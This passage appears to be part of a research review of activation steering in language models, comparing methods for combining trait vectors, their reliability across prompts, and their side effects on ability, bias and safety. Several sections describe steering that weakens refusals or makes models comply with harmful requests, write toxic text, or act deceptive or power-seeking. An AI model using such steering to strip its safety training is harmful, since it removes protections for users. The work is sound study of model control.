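Ghasemi and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B towards four and five tones at once. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, addition 4.64 and 4.58, and K-Steering 4.08 and 4.15. They give no unsteered score for these runs, but the unsteered model had averaged 5.16 with three tones, so it is possible that none of the methods helped and ORBIT only did the least harm.

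Joint gains can still be large when the traits are compatible. In Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT raised the casual tone score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert tone score from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell by about ten points.

ORBIT's developers chose the benchmark and the judge, and both choices could favour their method. Two checks address this concern. On 15 pairs drawn at random from all 13 TraitFactory traits, ORBIT averaged 4.67 and the next best method 3.51. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescored the Qwen answers on TraitFactory and ranked the methods in the same order for two and three traits. But both judges are language models, and they could share a bias towards answers that display a trait crudely.

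For each combination of traits, Ghasemi and colleagues searched for the largest strength at which addition and K-Steering still produced coherent text, and they tuned ORBIT's additive boost the same way. The scores therefore come from settings tuned for each combination. An engineer who lets users pick any mixture of traits would have to repeat that search for every mixture or accept worse results.

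### Less push for each trait

Gains can shrink even if the traits don't conflict. Suppose the vectors are perpendicular, and the text stays coherent only up to a total push of length 1. Two traits can then each get a push of 0.71, three can each get 0.58, and four can each get 0.50. Averaging four perpendicular vectors of length 1 weakens the push further, to 0.25 per trait, and the combined vector is only 0.5 long.

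This fits what Subbiah and colleagues found when they added more style traits on writing tasks from the PLUME benchmark. Trait scores fell under every method of combining the vectors, and with four traits most methods had no effect or moved the text in the wrong direction. But when they combined normalised vectors, coherence rose as they added traits, as expected if the combined vector keeps getting shorter. They suggest raising the steering strength to compensate, but note that this adds another setting to tune. A shorter vector can't explain why some traits moved in the wrong direction, so conflict between traits presumably plays a part as well.

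### The learned methods in ORBIT's tests

Ghasemi and colleagues also compared ORBIT with MAT-STEER, which learns a vector and a gate for each trait. On three TraitFactory traits in Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model scored 1.71 out of 10, MAT-STEER 1.78, addition 2.00 and ORBIT 3.46. ORBIT roughly doubled the unsteered score, but the model still showed the traits only weakly.

A second comparison used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The aim was to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, more coherent and less wordy, and GPT-4o judged the model's answers to 500 prompts. The comparison included MSRS, a method that learns separate subspaces for different traits.

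| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Wordiness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |

Both learned methods, MAT-STEER and MSRS, made the answers less helpful and less coherent, and neither made them less wordy. ORBIT's gains were modest, with helpfulness essentially unchanged. ORBIT also used different data. Its directions came from prompts that told the model to be, for example, concise or not, whereas MAT-STEER and MSRS learned from human ratings of existing answers. Answers whose ratings differ by a point or two also differ in many other ways, so the contrast was probably noisier. ORBIT's advantage may therefore come as much from good contrast pairs as from rotation.

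### Why K-Steering wins in one paper and loses in another

K-Steering does badly in ORBIT's tests, but Oozeer and colleagues found that it generally beat addition. They used ToneBank and a companion set, DebateMix, whose questions suit ten styles of argument. They measured how much steering changed the probability that a classifier applied to the model's final layer assigned to the wanted traits. On ToneBank with the open model OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised this probability by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three.

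At least part of this steep decline comes from the measure itself, which would fall as tones are added even if the steering were perfect. The classifier's probabilities for the six tones add up to 1, so without steering they average one sixth. Perfect steering towards one tone would raise its probability to 1, a gain of 0.83. Perfect steering towards two tones equally would raise each to only a half, and towards three, to a third.

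| Tones steered | Highest possible gain | K-Steering | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of the possible gain, which is not a decline. Its lead over addition was less consistent than the paper's text suggests. In Mistral 7B with two tones, addition gained 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09.

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement with ORBIT's tests, where a judge reads the text. When Oozeer and colleagues checked their own results with a judge, it favoured addition in all five cases where it disagreed with the classifier. Three of these were among the five comparisons with three traits, so the judge favoured addition over K-Steering in most of those comparisons.

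The addition baselines also differ in strength. Oozeer and colleagues contrasted each tone with the other tones, so the expert vector points partly away from concise answers and the concise vector points partly away from expert ones. The vectors therefore partly cancel when added. Ghasemi and colleagues contrasted each tone with its opposite, for example an expert with a complete novice, so their addition baseline used better vectors.

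Ghasemi and colleagues' version of K-Steering may also have been too weak. They searched strengths from 1 to 32, while Oozeer and colleagues typically searched up to 1,024. In Qwen, K-Steering left both the tones and the coherence almost unchanged. A search for the largest harmless strength should end close to the point where the text starts to break down, so this one probably reached its upper limit first. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the model's instruction training counteracts the steering on TraitFactory, but that wouldn't explain the lack of effect on ordinary tones, which addition changed easily. The limited range can't fully explain the results either, because in Llama 3.2 3B, K-Steering did reduce coherence and still gained less than addition. They also used a smaller classifier than Oozeer and colleagues did, and trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30.

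### A comparison across nine models

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, October 2026) tested prompting, addition, K-Steering and ORBIT on the same nine models, which came from five families and had 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair of traits combines one of nine answer languages with one of 14 behavioural directions, which are the two ends of seven traits, such as formal and informal, or truthful and deceptive. Each triple combines a language, a style and a safety-related trait. The scores are harmonic means out of 100, so failing on one trait lowers the score a lot.

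Their own method keeps ordinary difference-in-means vectors and learns only the gates. At each layer, a gate sets the strength of its vector to α = w·h + b, which can take any value, positive or negative. They train each gate alone, then train all the gates in a combination together with every vector active. Joint training on a pair uses 60 examples and takes under five minutes on one GPU.

| Method | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
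|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Addition | 74.8 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2 | 38.5 |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2 | 40.7 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 | 85.8 |

Addition's score falls by a third when a second trait is added. The last two rows are more informative because they use the same vectors and the same kind of gate. Training the gates together raises the score for pairs by almost 18 points, so much of the loss from combining traits must come from badly matched strengths. Better strengths can recover that loss without changing any vector's direction.

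In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made the two gates act more strongly at the same time, and the share of cases in which they had opposite signs rose from 29% to 61%. In those cases, one vector pushed towards its trait while the other pushed away from its own. ORBIT's gates can't do this because they never go below zero.

The triples leave out some of the hardest directions, including informality, toxicity and answering without reasoning, so the rise from 82.5 to 85.8 doesn't mean that three traits are easier to steer than two. Addition's score fell on the triples even without those directions, which makes its decline more convincing.

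ORBIT's lead over addition has disappeared here. Tuning probably isn't the cause, since Gurgurov and colleagues tuned ORBIT's boost for every combination but tuned addition only once per trait. The type of trait may matter more, because a judge gives a point for a slight push towards warmth, whereas an answer pushed slightly towards German stays in English. The ranking also depends heavily on the model. For pairs in Aya Expanse 8B, K-Steering scored 69.1, ORBIT 66.6 and addition 38.2, while in Qwen 2.5 3B addition led with 58.4, against 32.9 and 27.1 for the other two.

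A further problem with the K-Steering result is that Gurgurov and colleagues describe their classifier as linear, which would remove the method's main difference from addition. They also gave up on reproducing MAT-STEER because the second trait often had little visible effect, though they don't conclude that the method fails in general. Addition may have done worse because they applied it at every layer. Kang and colleagues got better results with language vectors when they chose the layers carefully.

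### Where prompting wins

The gates trained together beat prompting by a statistically significant margin in eight of the nine models for pairs of traits, and in all nine for triples. But much of the lead comes from two directions, complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text. Safety training makes models refuse when a prompt asks for either. When compliance with harmful requests was the only trait being steered, the gate scored 90.5 and prompting scored 8.4. Without these two directions, prompting has a higher single-trait average than the gates, 86.8 against 84.8.

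The same happens with some of the pairs. In Gemma 2 9B, the gates lead prompting by 82.5 to 76.6, but leaving out the two directions puts prompting ahead by 89.1 to 81.5. Prompting also moves ahead in Aya, by 82.3 to 75.8, while the gates keep a narrow lead of 82.0 to 80.2 in Gemma 2 2B. A written instruction may work better for an ordinary combination, such as a funny answer in Polish.

Prompting also scored higher, by 0.79 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, when Gurgurov and colleagues asked questions in seven languages they hadn't used to train the gates. The new languages may not explain the gap, because this test covered only the six style directions, and in Gemma 2 2B prompting led on those by 88.7 to 76.9 even in the languages used to train the gates.

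The jointly trained gates did worse on informality than on any other direction. On pairs that combine informality with a language in Gemma 2 9B, they scored 13.8, compared with 73.2 for addition, 71.9 for ORBIT and 64.1 for prompting. Choosing a method by its overall average would therefore give the worst of the four for this trait.

Joint training also makes vectors less convenient to reuse, because each combination of traits needs its own gates. Training gates for all 45 pairs of ten traits would take about three and a half hours at the reported speed, not counting triples.

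It is unclear whether any of these rankings hold in larger models. Within Qwen 2.5, the jointly trained gates scored 86.4, 85.1 and 86.6 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with no sign of decline. Kang and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they compared only addition and prompting.

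## How reliably a steering vector works across prompts, traits and strengths

Combining several steering vectors, or using one instead of fine-tuning, makes sense only if each vector works reliably on its own. Most steering results are averages over many prompts, which can hide prompts on which steering backfires. In an invented example, an engineer tries two vectors on ten prompts each and measures by how many percentage points steering raises the probability of an answer that shows the trait.

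| Vector | Prompts that move the right way | Prompts that move the wrong way | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, by +12 each | 0 | +12 |
| B | 6, by +30 each | 4, by −15 each | +12 |

The averages are equal, but vector B gives worse results than no steering on four prompts in ten. If the engineer then combines B with a second vector and gets poor results, they can't tell from the average whether the combination caused the problem or B was already unreliable.

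### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this prompt by prompt. They used two-option questions to build CAA vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each test question, they took the logit (the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability) of the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the logit of the other answer. The difference is 0 when both answers are equally likely, and 2 when the answer that shows the trait has a probability of 88%. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that stronger steering produces less of the trait.

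Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to produce negative slopes on about half the questions. But chance doesn't explain all the negative slopes, because for some behaviours with weak average effects, the questions fell into two clusters, and sometimes one whole cluster moved the wrong way.

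The answer format partly explains why steering works better on some questions than on others. Tan and colleagues balanced the contrast pairs so that (A) and (B), or "Yes" and "No", showed the trait equally often and should have cancelled out of the vector. The format still mattered. Steering towards corrigibility was more effective when the corrigible answer was (B), while steering towards a behaviour concerning self-awareness worked better when the matching answer was (A). For some behaviours, the letter and the "Yes" or "No" attached to the answer showing the trait explained much of the variation between questions. For others, most of the variation remained unexplained. Balancing can remove the letter from the vector, but it can't control how later layers respond to the vector in a particular format.

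This bias matters little in itself, because few people want to steer the choice between (A) and (B). But ordinary prompts may have similar features that nobody has thought to look for.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though usually less strongly. They transferred somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts. This is a problem because people often steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't normally show.

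### What predicts an unreliable vector

Behaviours that were hard to steer in one of these models tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests the cause is the examples or the behaviour itself. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. The count includes questions where the gap shrank only slightly, so it overstates how often steering would change an answer for the worse.

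They found two warning signs in the contrast pairs. One is disagreement between the pairs. For example, the differences (2,1) and (4,−1) average to (3,0), and both point in nearly the same direction as that average, with cosines of 0.89 and 0.97. The differences (3,4) and (3,−4) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.6. Both sets give the same steering vector, but it describes the second set much less well. Behaviours whose pairs agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

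The other sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations along the steering direction. The two groups were separate for behaviours that were easy to steer and overlapped for those that were difficult. An engineer can check for both problems before steering, using the activations used to compute the vector.

Collecting more pairs won't necessarily make a steering vector more reliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. The average converges whether or not the pairs point in similar directions, so a vector can be stable and still unreliable. Braun and colleagues also tried seven formats for the contrast prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples, but this didn't help much either. Vectors for the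 same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between formats, yet no format was clearly better than the rest.

Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so adding the same vector every time can't capture them. Alternatively, the right direction might exist and difference in means might miss it. The thesis's results with trained linear classifiers are not evidence for this alternative. The classifiers separated the two groups with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but Braun tested them on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

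Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relation between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples (a correlation of −0.045). This seems to contradict the finding about overlap, but they looked only at distance, and overlap also depends on how widely each group spreads. Two groups centred on −1 and 1 are well separated if their points stay within 0.2 of the centre, but overlap heavily if they spread by 5. The paper also describes the distance first as one between activations and then as one between trait scores, so it is unclear which was measured. The result does suggest that a long vector isn't necessarily effective.

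### Which traits respond

Bas and Novak tested steering on 50 behaviours, which makes their study one of the broadest comparisons of traits. The behaviours fall into five kinds: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and rules of style or format. For each behaviour, they gave 1,000 test prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. They compared steering with a plain instruction to play the part.

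| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Format rules varied widely. Steering produced double spacing well, but it often did worse than prompting at writing in capitals.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but the behaviours rank differently in their experiment on steering strength. Persona archetypes and format rules reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner as strength increased. Only the public figures scored badly in both rankings. The personality result also has no unsteered score for comparison, which matters because chat models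 show traits such as agreeableness by default.

Steering's largest gain over prompting was for hallucination, at more than 60 points. This may partly reflect damaged text, since the judge could easily score an answer that no longer addresses the question as a hallucination. Across all behaviours, steering averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, against roughly 80.

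The best steering strength also varied by trait. A minority of behaviours, mainly to do with format, benefited from strengths at which most others had already weakened. A single default strength would therefore be too high for many traits and too low for a few.

The usable steering strength also depends on how many examples the vector is built from. For the vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. Bas and Novak suggest that 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce noise enough to allow stronger steering. This is compatible with Braun's figure of 150 pairs for a stable vector, although the detailed curves cover only one persona.

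### What a change in behaviour costs in capability

If stronger steering damages the model, the useful question is how much behaviour can change for a given loss of ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The procedure was as follows:

1. Build a CAA vector at every layer, and scale the vectors for the different behaviours at each layer to the same length.
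2. Try every layer at strengths of −1 and 1. Then try the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. At that layer, choose the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The budget applies separately to three tests, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense.
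4. Fix these settings and test them on new questions, with no further tuning.

A setting meets the budget only if the largest loss in the 95% confidence interval is within it. For example, if accuracy fell by 0.5 points and the interval ran from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8, the setting would fail the 1-point budget but pass the 3-point one.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which at least one steering strength stayed within the budget, and the number in which, on new questions, the behaviour still changed and the losses stayed within the limit.

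| Budget | Some strength fitted the budget | Behaviour and capability both held up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Raj reports a success rate of 37.5% for the 1-point budget, but this leaves out the 32 cases in which no strength was acceptable. Out of all 56 cases, the success rate is 16% for the 1-point budget, 71% for the 3-point budget and 77% for the largest budget, so most of the benefit comes from allowing a loss of 3 points instead of 1. Raj acknowledges that sampling error probably accounts for some of the failures at 1 point, because with about 1,500 questions per test, the confidence interval can easily extend 1 point below the average.

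Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for tuning and 12.4 on new ones, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so well-chosen settings carry over to similar questions. But Raj counts a behaviour as confirmed if its *average* gain is reliably above zero, and given enough questions the invented vector B would pass that test as easily as vector A.

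Settings carry over less well between models. The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen 2.5. The budget also doesn't limit losses in abilities outside the three tests. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but an engineer whose users need arithmetic should still include an arithmetic test in the budget.

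### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also used the 3-point settings for open questions, with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

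Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering away from hallucination increased it. Success on two-option questions evidently doesn't reliably predict how steering will affect what the model writes freely.

Results for summarisation are more encouraging. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. Vectors from 100 contrast pairs controlled topic, sentiment and readability in all the models. But toxicity appeared only at strengths of about 2 or more, where the text was already badly degraded.

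At strengths above 2, the quality of the summaries fell in two stages. The models first made up facts to suit the trait, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then began to repeat words associated with it. The first stage is more dangerous for a user because the summary still reads well.

Prompting did almost no harm to quality, but in small models it gave less control than steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so it had a larger effect than the optimistic prompt only near the strength where quality starts to suffer. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective.

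Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move sentiment by roughly 0.5 in either direction, while steering with a matching prompt needed a strength of only 0.5. The combination does more damage than steering alone at the same strength, but it works at a lower strength.

### Whether instruction-tuned models resist steering

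In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared four base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They tried to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, into answers to general prompts such as "Imagine a world". CAA and two other steering methods worked on the base models but made their text considerably less fluent. On the instruction-tuned versions, the three methods scored barely above no steering and most answers looked unchanged, which would limit steering in most products.

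This can't be a general rule, because Raj's four models were all instruction-tuned and their behaviour did change. The task may explain part of the difference. Suddenly bringing up carrots conflicts with the user's request, which instruction tuning teaches a model to follow, whereas a more agreeable tone usually doesn't. Macocco and colleagues also found less resistance when they steered models away from toxic text, which safety training also discourages. Stronger steering might also have had more effect on the tuned versions, and Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best settings for each combination of model and method.

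The evidence on model size is contradictory. Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but in the summarisation experiments larger models were easier to control and harder to damage. The two teams steered at different places in the network and towards different traits, so neither trend is a reliable guide to how a larger model will respond.

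### How far better settings can help

Much of this unreliability may come from poor settings, or from steering every token with the same strength. Good evidence supports the first explanation. Raj found settings whose average effects carried over to new questions, and a moderate strength avoids most of the damage to free text.

Varying the strength has had more mixed results. Scalena and colleagues got better results by reducing the strength once the text showed the trait, and the learned gates used by Gurgurov and colleagues beat constant vectors even on single traits. Braun and colleagues tried a simpler rule for summaries, which left a token unsteered if its activation already lay further towards the trait than the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but generally weakened control too. They compared the rule only with constant steering at strength 1, so a lower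 constant strength might have done as well.

Prompts that steering moves the wrong way are harder to fix. Tan and colleagues found them even after choosing the best of all the layers, and turning the strength down to zero only stops the harm. If an engineer could switch off vector B for its four bad prompts, the average gain would rise from 12 points to 18, but those prompts would still lack the trait. Fixing them requires a negative strength or a different direction, and a way to recognise them in advance. A learned gate that can go below zero might manage this, although we couldn't confirm that from a higher average score alone. Such a gate would also make steering more like LoRA, whose effect already depends on the activation.

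## What steering changes besides the trait it targets

A steering vector can reliably change its target trait and still be a bad choice because of its other effects. Before Aravindan and colleagues repaired it with OPIUM, a corrigibility vector also made Qwen 2.5 7B comply with more harmful requests. Steering a single trait can therefore still create a conflict between two.

### How one vector moves several traits

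One cause is overlap between directions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably represents many more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in the extra concepts by using directions that overlap slightly. A push of length 10 along one direction then also moves the activations by 1 along any direction whose cosine with it is 0.1. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) consider this the simplest explanation for the side effects they measured in *SteeringSafety*, but did not test it.

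Later layers can magnify a small unintended change from steering. Suppose a later layer produces a refusal whenever the activation's component along some direction exceeds 5. If a steering vector unintentionally adds 1 to that component, it has no effect when the component was 2, but it turns an answer into a refusal when the component was 4.5. The same vector could be harmless on most prompts but completely change the responses to others.

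Some evidence suggests that side effects depend on the vector's direction and aren't just general damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that weak steering with some vectors raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Reversing the vectors erased the gains or turned them into losses. If the vectors only disturbed the model at random, both directions would presumably do about the same harm.

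### Which safety-related behaviours move

Siu and colleagues combined 18 datasets into a benchmark covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards five targets: fewer refusals of harmful requests, less explicit bias, less implicit bias, fewer invented facts, and fewer answers that conflict with the supplied text.

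They compared five methods. Two were CAA and directional ablation. A third, a variant of ablation, resets the component along the trait direction to the average of the negative examples instead of to zero. The other two add a principal component, one at a single layer and the other at several layers in succession.

To measure unintended change, which they call entanglement, they take every dataset outside the target area and compute

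E = √( mean of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but E is 7.1. E measures how much untargeted scores change, whether they improve or get worse, so a high E doesn't necessarily mean they got worse. Chance variation between runs also raises E.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever trait was targeted. Their average entanglement was above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models, while that of reasoning stayed below 2 in all three. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Weakening refusal usually made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations needlessly.

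Other side effects differed between models and between methods of building the steering vector. Weakening refusal severely damaged Llama's scores on explicit bias and everyday morality but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against answers that conflict with the supplied text moved political positions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Steering Llama towards fewer invented facts also reduced conflicts with the supplied text when the vector came from principal components, but increased them when it came from CAA. An engineer therefore can't rely on a list of side effects measured on another model or with another method.

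The refusal results come from removing a safeguard, which few products would do on purpose. Siu and colleagues didn't test adding a refusal vector, because that is known to make models refuse everything.

### Steering only on relevant prompts

To limit side effects, Siu and colleagues by default rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

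The alternative was conditional steering, which drops the filter but steers only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had about as few side effects as filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only slightly to the side effects. It did worse for bias because the bias questions closely resembled ordinary instructions, so it often steered when it should not have.

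A gate of this kind limits how many prompts the vector affects, but it doesn't change what the vector does to the prompts it does affect. Even conditional steering to stop Llama from contradicting the supplied text left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased, and worse at moral questions.

### The cost in fluency and general ability

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, 23 in all, including prompting, LoRA and SFT. Each method had to bring a given concept into the answers of Gemma 2 2B or 9B to general instructions. They used up to 500 concepts and 15 measures. One measure scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2, and three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The other eleven cover side effects:

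- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and exact instruction-following
- truthfulness, two forms of social bias, success of jailbreak attempts, and refusals of harmless requests

The composite score is the average of eleven losses, each expressed as a fraction of its measure's scale, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

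Side effects generally grew as the model expressed the concept more strongly. No steering method produced stronger expression than prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, a learned method with gated vectors in every layer, was one of the most effective steering methods. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Training-free methods generally had a worse trade-off between concept strength and side effects than learned ones.

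Giving all eleven measures equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of those sets, no method beat prompting on both effect and damage. This share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger when they drew weights that heavily favoured a few measures.

Steering can also do more damage in a language the engineer hasn't checked. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 in English and by the same amount, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

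The task probably favours prompting, since a written instruction is an easy way to get a model to mention something. Using a fixed layer may also have made plain vectors less effective, because every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one.

### When steering disturbs attention

Another explanation for lost ability is that steering makes the model attend to the wrong tokens. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. Each token's score s is the dot product of its key and the query, divided by a constant. The head gives each token a weight proportional to eˢ, and the weights add up to 1.

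*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector r to the query. This changes a token's score by λ(r·k)/√d, where λ is the steering strength, k is the token's key and d is the number of dimensions in the head. If every score rises by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same, so steering affects them only by changing the gaps between scores. For example, if one relevant token has a score of 3 and ten irrelevant ones have a score of 0, the relevant token gets 67% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap to 1, its share drops to 21%.

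On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from those tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it away. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking answered a maths problem by claiming the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

Preventing every change in attention would also prevent the steering, which works through those changes. Luo and colleagues therefore block only shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones, in a method called SKOP:

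1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary tasks. In each head, separate the tokens that receive 80% of the attention from the rest.
2. Subtract the keys of unimportant tokens from those of important ones, and find the main directions of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the gaps most.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The corrigibility score runs from 1 to 4, and the other columns show accuracy in percent, averaged over four steering targets.

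| Method | Corrigibility | Science questions | Common sense | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 2.79 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| LoRA | 2.68 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect and most of the model's ability. CAA reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing on the four-option science and common-sense questions. That is far worse than in Raj's experiments, probably because Luo and colleagues chose each strength for its effect on the trait, regardless of how much ability the model lost. SKOP's advantage over CAA might be smaller at the moderate strengths that a careful engineer would use.

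Luo and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they separated the part of the vector that SKOP removes from the part it keeps. The removed part caused most of the loss in ability, while the kept part produced most of the steering effect. SKOP also preserved more accuracy than query steering on long texts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens while steered to put its answer in quotation marks, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

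The analysis covers only vectors added to queries. CAA adds its vector to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys and the input to every later MLP, so disturbed attention may explain only part of the damage CAA causes.

### Steering three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. Coherence collapsed at strengths where MMLU scores had changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one. The researchers blame the collapse on steering in the residual stream, which they suspect also amplifies material unrelated to the trait.

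A multiple-choice question needs only a one-token answer, so it can miss damage that builds up over a paragraph. This may partly explain why reasoning looked so robust in the tests by Siu and colleagues, which were also multiple-choice. Performance on school mathematics, which requires several written steps, fell much more in the experiments by Raj and by Luo and colleagues.

To find where a persona arises, Izawa and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer. The vector's direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama) and then stayed about the same. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the vector for the layer's whole attention output. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Switching off the high-scoring heads in this layer and two other layers in Qwen made prompts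 that asked for a persona much less effective, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady.

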